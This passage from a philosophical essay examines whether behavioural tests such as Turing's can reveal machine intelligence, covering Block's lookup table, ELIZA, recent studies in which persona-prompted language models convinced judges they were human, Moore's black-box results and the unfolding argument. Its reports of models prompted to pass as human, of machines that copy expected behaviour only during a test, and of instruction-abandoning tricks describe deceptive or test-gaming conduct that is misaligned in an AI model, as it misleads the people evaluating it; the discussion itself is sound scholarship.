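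The argument also applies, in principle, to Harnad's proposal to test a robot's physical behaviour as well as its conversation. Block imagines Martians whose eyes send their brains a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, so the number of possible sequences in an hour is finite too. Programmers could list a response to each sequence and put the list in a robot.

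### Why the table doesn't think

Suppose you tell the machine that you live in Leeds, and half an hour later you ask whether you could walk from home to York before lunch. It answers sensibly without recalling where you live, estimating the distance or considering the time. It compares what you have typed with what is on the tape. Somebody worked out the answer beforehand, for an imaginary conversation that happens to match yours.

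Pelczar accepts that such a machine thinks. Others may object that Block changes the meaning of "intelligent" by making it depend on what goes on inside. Block answers with a story about Jones, who plays chess brilliantly against two grandmasters at once. You take him for a genius until you learn that he copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. You would then stop calling him a genius, without feeling that the word's meaning had changed.

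The story is persuasive, although Jones is much easier to expose than the table. Jones would have no moves to copy if either grandmaster left the room, while asking the table more questions within the hour would not expose it. Still, Block's argument requires only that people already treat a good performance as misleading when they learn that it merely echoes somebody else's intelligence.

Block argues that psychologism, as he defines it, is fair to minds that work differently from ours. It requires only that intelligent behaviour must not come from at least one particular kind of processing. He imagines that we meet Martians who behave just like us, trade with us, make films we enjoy and write for our journals. Psychologists from both planets then discover that human and Martian minds work on very different principles, as if two teams of engineers had designed them. One team might have written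 rules for drawing inferences directly from English sentences, while the other translated the sentences into a logical notation first, which makes the rules simpler but adds the work of translating. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that the Martians were intelligent, and psychologism doesn't imply that denial, because they don't use the kind of processing it rules out.

He admits that he can't say exactly what the table lacks. He calls it richness of information processing, which may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving. He points out that we could reject a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive without having a better one. That is a fair way to refute a definition, but it gives little help to someone testing a machine that is much more complicated than the table and much less familiar than a person.

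In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle imagines a man in a room who answers messages in Chinese by following an English rulebook. He argues that no program is enough for understanding, because a man could follow its rules and understand nothing. Searle says this goes beyond the point that machines can have the same inputs and outputs while working on different principles. Block, by contrast, objects only to processing that is too simple, and he believes that some systems that only manipulate symbols are intelligent. Some of Searle's critics say that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Block's argument doesn't depend on who is right, because he is judging the whole machine, including its tape.

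### The people who wrote the replies

The table's replies are witty and well informed because its programmers were. Block rejects some readers' objection that, by this reasoning, the intelligence of any artificial machine would belong to its makers. If engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to her parents. But if the table makes a clever pun, an identifiable programmer thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation.

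A defender of Turing's test might say that it has therefore worked, because the interrogator has detected real intelligence and is mistaken only about where it is. This describes Moor's hidden operator or a two-way radio quite well, since in both cases somebody hears the question and thinks about it. But nobody thinks about a question put to the lookup table, whose programmers may have died years before. The test was also supposed to assess the machine, so a pass that depends on somebody else's ability is a false positive.

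Block adds in a note that the table would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, without programmers. This seems right, but such an accident is so improbable that anyone who found a working table could safely infer that intelligent people had made it.

### How large the table would be

Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 words and a conversation is 1,000 words long. Each word has 10,000 possibilities, so the number of strings is 10,000^1,000, or 10^4,000. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If every atom stored a whole conversation, the machine would still need the atoms of 10^3,920 universes.

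Most of these strings are gibberish, so Block considers a more generous estimate. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical 20-word English sentences. If 10^15 of them also make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10^1,500 strings. The tree version is smaller because it branches only when the interrogator types. If she types 50 of the 100 sentences, the final level of the tree still has 10^750 branches.

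Block suggests limiting the conversation to Basic English, a simplified English with 850 words, but that vocabulary still allows about 10^2,929 strings of 1,000 words. He also imagines a universe in which matter is infinitely divisible and creatures the size of electrons keep the records. His argument doesn't depend on either proposal, because he is refuting a definition. If "intelligent" meant "able to reply sensibly to anything", an unintelligent machine with that ability would be logically impossible, like a married bachelor, whatever the laws of physics.

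This is a good reply to someone who identifies intelligence with a capacity to converse, but it doesn't help Hawkins get from step 4 to step 5. Moor claimed that passing a demanding test is good evidence of thought, not that a thoughtless machine with perfect answers is inconceivable. Evidence can be good even if we can imagine a case where it misleads. For example, we can imagine a thermometer that shows the right temperature all day by luck, but that doesn't give us a reason to distrust ordinary thermometers.

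### Why a tester need not worry about the table

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber makes this point precisely in "The Turing Test as Interactive Proof" (2007). In an interactive proof, a questioner tests for an ability by asking unpredictable questions until the chance of passing without it is as small as she likes. If the machine must fit inside the universe, she needs surprisingly few questions to rule out a lookup table.

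With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible strings of 20 words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A table with one entry for every atom would therefore be full by the time the interrogator had typed 20 words. That count includes gibberish, but even if only ten words made sense at each point, the table would be full after 80 words. If every atom contained a whole universe of further atoms, and the table had an entry for each of those, it would be full after another 80 words.

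The interrogator has to be unpredictable. If the programmers know that she will choose from a list of 1,000 questions, they can write 1,000 replies, and a modest computer can store them.

Turing's three-position wheel shows why a mechanism can do what a table can't. Each second, someone can hold the lever or leave it free, so the number of possible histories keeps doubling. There are more than a million after 20 seconds, and more than the number of atoms in the universe within four and a half minutes. A tape that stored the lamp's state for each history would soon be impossibly long, but the wheel gets the lamp right indefinitely with only three positions.

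The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in "Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity" (2011) that this difference bears on what we should say about minds. Complexity theory studies how the time and storage a task requires grow as the task gets longer. The table's storage grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while a person's brain doesn't grow at all. On this approach, it matters both whether a machine can give sensible answers and whether it can do so with reasonable resources.

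Dennett had made a similar suggestion in 1978, in reply to an early version of Block's paper. He proposed to define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that Dennett was conceding his main point, since the definition places a condition on what happens inside the machine. Block is right, and anyone who accepts Dennett's definition should also accept step 4. But Shieber's argument doesn't require a new definition of intelligence, because the interrogator can rely on the limited size of the universe without looking inside the machine.

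Block also asks whether Dennett means that an intelligent system must avoid the explosion altogether or only delay it for long enough. If the system must avoid it altogether, humans may not qualify, because our own methods might also fail on long enough tasks. If delaying it is enough, a smaller variant of the table might manage that for an hour. Block suggests a hybrid that stores relatively few conversations and uses a set of tricks for everything else. It would only have to do as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject.

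### Adding without a table

Hector Levesque, an AI researcher who works on knowledge representation, gave a simpler example of the same problem in "Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?" (2009). He replaced Searle's Chinese messages with sums. A man who doesn't know how to add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, looks in a book and hands back the totals. If the book contains only the answers, it needs an entry for every possible list. Each list has 200 digits, so the book would need 10^200 entries, which is too many for it to exist.

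A book that could exist would be very short, because it would need only a table of the 100 sums of two single digits and instructions for working through the columns and carrying. The man could finish the addition in a few hundred steps. Levesque argues that someone who memorised this book and followed it would have learned to add. We can say that the man gets the right answers without being able to add only if we imagine him using the impossible book.

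This is a strong reply if the ability is adding, because adding is getting from any set of numbers to their sum by a general method. Understanding addition may require more, since the man might treat the digits as meaningless shapes and have no idea that his answer could be the total number of sheep in twenty flocks. Levesque therefore has a better answer to Block than to Searle, who would say that the man has followed a program and still doesn't know what the symbols mean.

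Conversation might also be unlike addition, because nobody knows whether every compact method for replying sensibly amounts to thinking. Block's possible exception is a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body. It wouldn't need a longer program for a longer conversation. He thinks such a machine wouldn't be doing philosophy when it reproduced your side of a philosophical discussion, although he admits he hasn't properly argued for this. Many functionalists would disagree, since the calculation would contain a detailed counterpart of whatever thinking goes on in you.

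The lookup table is therefore too large for a tester to encounter, but other machines that answer without thought need not be. The programs that have misled people are much smaller than either of Block's machines, and they succeeded because the judges didn't test them very hard.

### ELIZA

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program whose best-known version imitates a psychotherapist. It searches each remark for words on a ranked list. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so if you type that your father is afraid of everybody, ELIZA responds with a question about what else comes to mind when you think of your father. It also changes "you" to "I" and "me" to "you" so that it can repeat your sentence as a question. If a remark contains no useful word, ELIZA may return to something you said earlier about "my boyfriend" or "my mother", or, if that fails, use a stock line. A version described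 by Block takes about 200 lines of code.

Weizenbaum's secretary once asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. At a competition in Boston in 1991, five of ten judges decided that a variant of the program was human. The rules forbade tricky questions, but Block, who was one of the referees, says that he and his colleagues didn't enforce that rule and that most of the judges didn't know how to ask a tricky question. The program's topic was "whimsical conversation", which excused almost any reply. But one judge accused it of trying to make things difficult for him and added "aren't you?", and the program gave a garbled reply that ended with the same words.

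One slightly unusual sentence was enough to expose ELIZA, so it doesn't refute Dennett's claim that nothing could win an unrestricted imitation game without a wide range of other abilities. But Dennett's claim assumes an interrogator who tries such sentences, and five of the judges in Boston mistook a program for a human, though hardly anyone would say that program thinks.

### GPT-4.5 and the persona

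In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen used ELIZA to check whether their judges were paying attention. This preprint is the source of the 73 per cent result for GPT-4.5 that Chen and colleagues cite. Their peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), explains more fully how the machines won.

The two experiments involved 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one she thought was human. The median length of a round was eight messages.

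Jones and Bergen told every language model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also told some of the models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

| Machine | Won against undergraduates' choice of human | Won among online participants | Overall |
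|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

None of these machines is a lookup table like Block's. LLaMa has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its replies. Even if each parameter stored one reply, there would be too few to cover the trillion possible three-word strings from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. LLaMa must produce most of its replies in some other way, but that doesn't settle whether it thinks.

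ELIZA's result shows how unreliable a single judge is and how much repetition helps. ELIZA won 31 of its 133 games, so a judge preferred it to a real person nearly a quarter of the time. In a panel of ten such judges, at least half would choose ELIZA about 6 per cent of the time. Over all 133 games, its win rate was far below half in both groups, so there was no danger of mistaking it for a person.

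It is harder to explain why judges chose ELIZA, a program that rearranges pronouns, at almost the same rate as GPT-4o, which can do vastly more. GPT-4.5 without the persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Telling GPT-4.5 to be shy and use slang doubled its win rate, much more plausibly by making it seem more human than by making it more intelligent. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

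The researchers chose the persona, which raises the question Block asked about the table's programmers. Jones and Bergen consider whether some of the credit for a pass belongs to whoever wrote the prompt. Some of it surely does, since the models did so much worse without the persona prompt. But GPT-4.5 still had to produce its own replies, whereas the table's programmers wrote every reply in advance.

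The judges made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's imagined examiner did with the sonnet, in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style. Judges who typed something strange, or used a familiar trick for getting a language model to abandon its instructions, were the most accurate, although Jones and Bergen warn that these judges may simply have been better at the game. A pass under these conditions is evidence that a machine can make convincing small talk for five minutes, but much weaker evidence that it has the wide range of abilities Dennett expected of a winner.

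### Longer tests and other languages

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another experiment with fifteen-minute games. It included 205 online participants and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they tested GPT-5 alongside LLaMa. They count three systems that won at least half of their games, and GPT-5 must be the third, because ELIZA and GPT-4o won far less than half of theirs. So even with the extra time, judges couldn't reliably pick out the machine.

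In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tried to make the test harder by running it in Finnish. Models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. Judges questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2 with no time limit, and games took 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers reduced their own influence on the model's performance by showing it the instructions for human players and asking it to write its own prompt. They added only a rule to match the length of the human's answers.

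Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the judges would do better than chance, and they count the result as a pass. With so few games, the true rate of correct verdicts could easily be as low as 35 per cent or as high as 69 per cent, so the experiment can't show that the model was indistinguishable from a person. It does weaken the suggestion that a machine can pass only if researchers write a persona for it.

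Like some of the American judges, the judges in Finland often went wrong by relying on language. Their judgments based on language, such as taking slang or a missing comma as a sign of a human author, were wrong more often than right. Questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models worked better. Segersven and Henttonen mention a test among rock climbers in which a model got the facts and the slang right but couldn't discuss fear convincingly. An interrogator with relevant experience may therefore catch a machine that would fool most people.

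Other versions of the test give very different results. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. When the partner was a model, players guessed correctly 60 per cent of the time. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests of 37 AI systems on conversation and other tasks, such as captioning images and detecting objects. Speech is still much harder to imitate than text, according to *Human or Machine?* (2026). The most successful system passed as human in 38 per cent of its English dialogues, compared with 87 per cent for real speakers.

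## How much tests from outside can reveal about the process inside

The lookup-table machine gives a good reason to accept step 4 of the argument drawn from Hawkins, that intelligence is not an input-output mapping. It gives much weaker support to step 5, that behavioural tests cannot capture intelligence. Two different processes can be easy to tell apart from outside if the difference affects what the system does in a situation an examiner can arrange. To reach step 5, a critic has to show that the differences that matter for intelligence have no such effect on behaviour.

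### Two programs that add

Two programs could each add any two numbers from 0 to 99. One, the carrying program, adds the way children learn to at school. Given 47 and 38, it adds 7 and 8, writes down 5, carries 1, adds 4, 3 and the carried 1, and answers 85. Like the short book in Levesque's example, it needs only the 100 sums of two single digits. The other, the table program, stores an answer to each of the 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible questions. Given 47 and 38, it goes to row 47 and column 38 and prints 85. Unlike Levesque's long book of answers, this table would fit easily on a phone, so an examiner can't dismiss it as too large to exist.

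In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels of explanation that help describe this difference. The computational level covers what a system computes, which for both programs is the sum of two numbers. The algorithmic level covers how the system computes it, by carrying or by looking up the answer. The implementational level covers the physical parts that do the work, which might be silicon chips, brass gears, or a child with a pencil. *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) points out that Turing's test operates only at the computational level, because it checks only whether a system has the right input-output mapping.

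The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). A program is weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same answers, and strongly equivalent if it also reaches them by the same process. Any program that adds correctly is weakly equivalent to a child who adds correctly, but only one that carries could be strongly equivalent to a child who works column by column. A psychologist who wants to explain how children add needs strong equivalence, though weak equivalence is enough for a shopkeeper who just wants the right total.

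### Telling the programs apart

An examiner who only marks answers to two-digit sums can't tell which program she has, even if she asks all 10,000 questions. But she could time the answers. Suppose the carrying program takes one step for each column and an extra step to carry, so it needs two steps for 42 + 35 and three for 47 + 38. Of the 10,000 questions, 4,500 require a carry from the units column, and the carrying program would answer these more slowly. The table program goes directly to the right entry, so it takes the same time on every question.

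Timing the answers is still a behavioural test, and Turing's interrogator could do it too. The two programs have the same input-output mapping only if the output doesn't include when each answer arrives. Running the carrying program on a slower computer would lengthen all the times, but sums with a carry would still take longer than the others.

Mistakes can also reveal something about the process inside. Suppose someone corrupts one stored entry in each program. If the carrying program's entry for 7 + 8 changes from 15 to 14, the program gets all 199 sums with 7 above 8 in either column wrong, including 47 + 38 and 57 + 38. If the table program's entry for 47 + 38 changes, the program gets that sum wrong but still answers 57 + 38 correctly. Damage that stops the carrying program from carrying a one from the units column to the tens column would make exactly 4,500 answers too small by ten.

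Damaging a program is not a purely behavioural test, because someone must first access its internals. Neuropsychologists instead study patients' existing injuries. If one patient has lost one ability but kept another, and a second patient shows the reverse, researchers infer that the two abilities depend on at least partly separate systems in the brain.

The easiest test is to ask both programs for 247 + 138. The carrying program can repeat its routine for one more column and answer 385, but the table program has no entry for that sum.

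None of this is conclusive. A programmer might have written the carrying program for exactly two columns, and it would then fail on 247 + 138 too. She might also have disguised the table program by adding a short delay whenever the sum involves a carry, and by extending the table to the million sums of numbers below 1,000. With enough work, a disguised table could pass any test that its programmer had thought of. But she would have to know when a carrying program slows down to put the delays in the right places. Carrying is the simpler explanation of the timing, since the disguised table has the same timing only because she copied it from a carrying program. An examiner with no reason to suspect a disguise should therefore conclude that the program carries.

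The disguise also needs more storage as the numbers get longer, for the same reason that Levesque's long book could not exist. Fagan (2026), in *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety*, scores a system by dividing the amount of successful output by the amount of stored information that supports it. As the possible questions get longer, a table's score falls towards zero, but the score of a compact set of rules doesn't. Fagan calls the score "operational consciousness", a misleading name, since a pocket calculator would do well on it. The score does measure something that marks for correct answers leave out, but to calculate it an examiner would need to know how much each program stores.

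### Moore's black boxes

The mathematician Edward Moore worked out what an examiner can learn about a machine without opening it. His 1956 paper "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" appeared in *Automata Studies*, the collection in which Shannon and McCarthy described their dictionary machine. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. The current state and the input determine the next state, and each state has a fixed output. Turing's three-position wheel is such a machine, with its positions as the states and its lamp as the output.

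Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out a machine if the examiner doesn't know how many states it might have. Suppose her experiment on the wheel lasts k steps. Somebody could build a second machine that behaves like the wheel for k steps and then keeps its lamp off, whatever anyone does with the lever. Her experiment would give the same results with either machine. A longer experiment would tell these two apart, but somebody could build another machine that behaves like the wheel for the whole of that experiment too.

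But the impostor has to keep track of time, and it can do so only by passing through different states. An impostor that copies the wheel perfectly for 1,000 seconds before differing from it, whatever anyone does with the lever, needs at least 1,000 states. A limit on the number of states therefore limits how long an impostor can wait. If the examiner knows that the machine in a box has at most ten states, she knows that any difference from the wheel will appear within 11 seconds on some sequence of lever movements. There are 2^11 = 2,048 sequences of that length. If she can restart the machine each time, she can try them all in a little over six hours, and will then know whether the lamp will always follow the wheel's rule.

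Even then, the examiner may not know everything about the inside. The six-position wheel has the same mapping as the three-position one, so it would pass all 2,048 tests. Moore's positive results concern machines without such duplicate states. If the examiner has only one copy and can't restart it, Moore also requires that the machine can get from any state to any other, because otherwise one wrong move could jam it for good and prevent her from exploring the rest.

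In practice, knowing the limit on a machine's states seldom makes anyone certain. A device with just 100 bits of memory can have 2^100 states, which is more than 10^30. At a billion steps a second, a counter of that size could run for longer than the age of the universe before the machine changed its behaviour. The examiner therefore has to assume that a machine which has long behaved like a wheel will continue to do so. That assumption is less safe for a machine built to pass tests than for a wheel.

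Moore's negative result shows that behaviour can't prove what is inside a machine when the examiner knows nothing else about it. The same is true of most scientific evidence, since a finite set of observations always fits more than one theory. Scientists use background knowledge to decide which of those theories to take seriously. Moore's result therefore doesn't support step 5 in the way a critic might hope.

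### Turning objects in the mind

Psychologists have inferred hidden processes in people in much the same way. In a 1971 study in *Science*, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of line drawings of three-dimensional block structures. Participants had to decide whether each pair showed the same structure from two angles or two structures that were mirror images.

People's response time when comparing two objects rose in proportion to the angle between them, by roughly one second for every 60 degrees, whether the object had turned in the plane of the picture or in depth. If people had been comparing lists of features, the angle shouldn't have mattered. The natural explanation is that they turned one object in their minds until it lined up with the other. Lynn Cooper and Shepard reported further evidence in 1973. People could prepare to turn an object in a particular direction,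 and objects that were already part of the way round produced intermediate times.

Nobody saw the rotation itself, and the only evidence was drawings, answers and response times. This was therefore a behavioural test, and it revealed something about the process that the answers alone would not have shown. It is a counterexample to any version of step 5 on which behaviour never reveals how a system thinks.

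The response times are good evidence that people go through more intermediate stages when the angle is larger, but they don't settle whether those stages resemble pictures. A system could store each object as a list of coordinates, change the numbers a little at a time, and take just as long. Konigsberg therefore overstates what the times can show in writing that the result left no choice but to accept an internal process whose structure mirrors physical rotation. Pylyshyn and Stephen Kosslyn argued for years about whether the stages are like pictures, and in 1978 John Anderson questioned whether researchers could ever decide such cases from behaviour alone, since some models with different structures predict the same behaviour.

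Like response times, the accuracy of people's answers can reveal something about the process inside. In 1960 George Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for 50 milliseconds. When he asked for all the letters, they could usually report only four or five. But when a tone immediately afterwards told them which row to report, they could name nearly all its letters. They hadn't known which row he would choose, so they must briefly have had most of the twelve letters available. The later the tone came, the worse they did, as one would expect if the information fades quickly. Asking for all the letters had given a false negative, which Sperling corrected with another behavioural test.

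Testing people on unfamiliar cases can help show whether they are applying a rule or recalling memorised answers. In a 1958 experiment, Jean Berko showed children a picture of an invented creature called a wug, then a picture of two of them. Children as young as four could supply the plural "wugs", although they had never heard the word and so couldn't have memorised it. Children's mistakes provide similar evidence. A child who says "goed" is applying a rule where it doesn't belong rather than copying adults, who don't say it.

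These inferences depend on assumptions about people. Vorobeva, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly's *Behavioral Evidence is Still Insufficient to Identify Consciousness* mainly argues that a response identifies a mental state only if the response could not have occurred without that state. Psychologists can assume that the people they study all think in roughly the same way and that none of them is a lookup table. But a computer program can have any structure, so the same response may come from an entirely different process. The need for such assumptions is much like Moore's requirement that the examiner know what class of machine is in the box.

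Vorobeva and colleagues are right that a test designed for people can mislead when the subject is a machine. But their main example of a deceptive machine is an input-output table, and Shieber calculated that a complete table for conversation would not fit in the universe. We also know something about most programs, such as how much they store and what their developers trained them on. These facts support weaker conclusions than our knowledge of other people does, but they let us rule out some mechanisms. Vorobeva and colleagues go too far in concluding that behaviour can never be sufficient evidence of consciousness, unless "sufficient" means that no other explanation is possible.

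### Konigsberg's charge against AI evaluation

Konigsberg argues that people who evaluate AI systems are repeating a mistake that psychologists once made. In 1913 John B. Watson proposed that psychology should deal only with observable behaviour, and for about forty years many psychologists refused to explain behaviour by internal processes. The cognitive revolution, which began in the late 1950s, made such explanations respectable again. According to Konigsberg, Turing imposed a similar restriction on the study of machines, and the designers of benchmarks (standard sets of questions used to compare AI systems) inherited it.

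Konigsberg's main argument is that many mechanisms can produce the same output. He writes M(o) for the set of mechanisms that could have produced an output o. If o is the answer 85, M(o) includes the carrying program, the table program and a lucky guess. If o is a language model's correct answer to a mathematical problem, the model might have worked it out, recalled a similar problem from its training, or picked up on a superficial feature of the question. These mechanisms don't deserve the same credit, but the examiner sees only o. Konigsberg concludes that a better benchmark could not solve the problem, because it affects every evaluation that observes only inputs and outputs.

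Konigsberg is right that a single answer can't show which mechanism produced it. But an examiner can ask more questions, and each new answer can rule out some mechanisms. Two-digit sums can't distinguish a program that calculates from one that looks up answers in a table of 10,000 sums, but answering 385 to 247 + 138 rules out the table. As Moore's result implies, some other mechanism that would give the same answers will always remain. Konigsberg's conclusion follows only if, whatever tests are used, the remaining mechanisms include both intelligent and unintelligent ones that are plausible, and he doesn't show this.

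Konigsberg does give one reason to take disguises more seriously in language models. Developers often train models on people's judgements of which answers are better, and people prefer answers that seem thoughtful and intelligent. Training can therefore make a model better at seeming to reason, whether or not it reasons. This is a good reason to distrust a fluent tone, but a weaker reason to distrust success on a new kind of problem, because seeming thoughtful doesn't supply the correct answer.

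Konigsberg's best evidence comes from altered test questions. In a 2023 study, Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence containing a number to school arithmetic problems. A problem about the price of apples might also mention that there were 15 books on a shelf. In some conditions, GPT-3.5 and other models of that time did more than 20 percentage points worse. Since the arithmetic hadn't changed, Konigsberg infers that the models had been matching problems to similar ones from their training.

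He says the researchers who run such tests have gone "beyond the behavioral framework". But they gave the models different questions and recorded the answers, which are still inputs and outputs. Turing's imaginary examiner did the same when he suggested replacing "a summer's day" with "a winter's day" to see whether the witness understood the sonnet. The study by Shi and colleagues is evidence against relying on one fixed set of questions, and it is a successful use of behavioural testing.

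Konigsberg doesn't distinguish consistently between behavioural evidence and evidence about process. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, he counts the text as another behavioural output, which may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. By that standard, the answer to an altered question is also a behavioural output, but he lists altered inputs, along with studies of a model's internal circuits, among the ways to obtain evidence about process. We can resolve this by distinguishing the source of evidence from what it is evidence of. The altered arithmetic problems provide behavioural evidence about an internal process, just as the response times did for mental rotation.

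The history of psychology supports this reading better than it supports Konigsberg's claim about benchmarks. Shepard, Sperling and Berko designed better behavioural experiments and explained the results by internal processes, without needing to look inside anyone's head. Konigsberg himself says that the cognitive revolution kept behavioural evidence and rejected only the idea that it was enough. If AI researchers followed that example, they would still need better tests, along with theories of how each mechanism would perform on them.

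It can be hard to predict how each mechanism would behave. Konigsberg suggests comparing problems with a familiar structure and new content to problems with a new structure and familiar content. He expects a system that reasons to do well on the first kind and struggle with the second, and a system that memorises to do the opposite. The adding programs don't quite fit this prediction. The sum 247 + 138 has a familiar structure and new digits, and the carrying program does better on it, as he expects. But if the examiner asks which number added to 38 makes 85, the structure is new and the numbers are familiar, and neither program can answer unless somebody has written a way to search backwards. The table program relies entirely on memorised answers, yet it fails on both kinds of problem.

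The drop in the models' scores needs careful interpretation for a similar reason. People who understand arithmetic can also stumble over an irrelevant number, especially if they assume that everything in a school problem has a purpose. To tell distraction from memorisation, researchers would want to know how people do on the same altered problems, and whether the models do better if the question includes a warning that some information is irrelevant.

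### Finer behavioural tests

In *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, Bonard (2024) is more optimistic about behavioural evidence. He proposes identifying the mental abilities that human communication requires, finding experiments that test for each, and running them on an AI system. Results like those of humans would be evidence that the system can communicate in the full sense, by recognising what other speakers intend. Bonard is a functionalist, not a behaviourist, because he treats behaviour as evidence of internal processing and not as the same thing. He points out that people knew they could communicate long before anyone understood how the brain does it.

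His proposal has an advantage over marking answers, because cognitive psychologists have spent decades designing experiments that distinguish between different ways of doing the same task. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave some of these experiments to GPT-3, an early large language model. It did better than people on some of them, but small changes to the wording could make its answers badly wrong, and it did very poorly on a causal reasoning task. These results reveal more about how GPT-3 worked than its average score would.

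Bonard warns about shortcuts, rules that succeed on a standard test and fail elsewhere. For example, an image classifier that appears to recognise cows may be partly recognising grass, and a photograph of a cow without grass will reveal this. He recommends testing systems on material that differs systematically from their training data, and not crediting them with an advanced ability if a shortcut would explain the result. The three-digit sum is based on this reasoning. He admits that these precautions reduce the problem of shortcuts but don't address the deeper problem of how to infer mental abilities from behaviour.

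Bonard also considers a version of Block's machine, a robot that looks up its replies in a table of predictions about what a particular person would say. He concedes that the robot might pass a standard psychological test, but argues that finer tests of what happens between hearing a sentence and replying to it could tell the robot apart from a person.

This answer works only because Bonard uses "behaviour" very broadly. He includes response times, which an examiner can measure from outside, but also the activity of brains and artificial neural networks. One of his examples compares brain scans of people reading words with the strings of numbers that language models use to represent the same words. The researchers found a strong similarity in structure, but they had to look inside both systems to find it, so this is white-box evidence. If a table's programmers had copied the person's response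 times as well as her words, outputs alone would not tell the two apart, and Bonard would have to rely on what he could see inside.

Konigsberg and Bonard therefore disagree less than they seem to. Konigsberg uses "behaviour" so narrowly that a change to the question counts as something else, while Bonard uses it so broadly that it includes brain activity. Both recommend asking unusual questions and looking inside when possible. They still disagree about how much an examiner can learn from unusual questions alone. The adding programs suggest that an examiner can learn a good deal this way if they have a short list of plausible mechanisms.

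### The unfolding argument

An opposite worry is that, if two systems would give the same outputs in every possible test, the claim that only one of them has a mind may not be scientific. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) raises this worry about certain theories of consciousness. Its argument concerns experience rather than intelligence, but it is also relevant to the view that what matters about a mind may never show in its outputs.

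Some researchers criticise theories on which a system is conscious because of how its parts affect one another. One such theory, recurrent processing theory, holds that consciousness requires signals to loop back to parts they have already passed through. This can happen in a recurrent network but not in a feedforward network, where signals travel only one way. Another, integrated information theory, assigns each system a number, φ (phi), calculated from how its parts interact. A feedforward network always has a φ of zero, so according to the theory it is never conscious, however it behaves.

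The difficulty is that a feedforward network can do anything a recurrent network does, to any degree of accuracy. Turing's wheel, for example, involves a loop, because each new position depends on the last one. Suppose we replace the wheel with a row of ten stages. Each second, the next stage in the row receives the position from the stage before, moves it on by one if the lever is free, and operates the lamp accordingly. No signal goes back, but for ten seconds the lamp behaves exactly as the wheel's would. Doerig and colleagues call this unfolding. A test longer than ten seconds would expose the row, but every experiment ends, and a builder can make the row long enough to outlast it. An unfolded network often needs many more parts than the original.

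Doerig and colleagues rest their conclusion on four premises, which in simplified form are these:

1. Scientists who study consciousness rely on physical measurements, based on what people report about their experiences.
2. For every recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same input-output mapping, and the reverse.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same mapping, unless it measures their internal workings.
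4. Scientists cannot take brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the outset, because they are trying to discover how brain activity produces consciousness.

Suppose a recurrent robot and its unfolded copy both report seeing a red house. If the reports are good evidence of consciousness, then the unfolded copy is conscious and integrated information theory is false. If the theory's defenders say the copy is unconscious despite its reports, no experiment on the two robots could support them, and their only reason is the theory itself. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind are either false or outside science.

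"The Unfolding Argument" counts electrical or magnetic stimulation of the brain as an input, so an experiment that interferes directly with the brain is still a mapping from inputs to outputs. This claim is more questionable than the rest of the argument, because an electrode placed in the loop of a recurrent network has no obvious counterpart in the unfolded network, which has different parts. A builder could design the unfolded copy to respond correctly to that electrode too, but she would have to know about the experiment beforehand, just as the programmer who disguised the table had to know about the delays.

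The main reply rejects the fourth premise because, with it, the argument would count against nearly all theories of consciousness, including those that Doerig and colleagues do not mean to attack. Almost every theory makes some claim about what goes on inside a system, and one can usually imagine changing the inside while keeping the reports the same. Without the premise, scientists may use brain measurements to test a theory, and two systems with the same outputs need not count as the same evidence.

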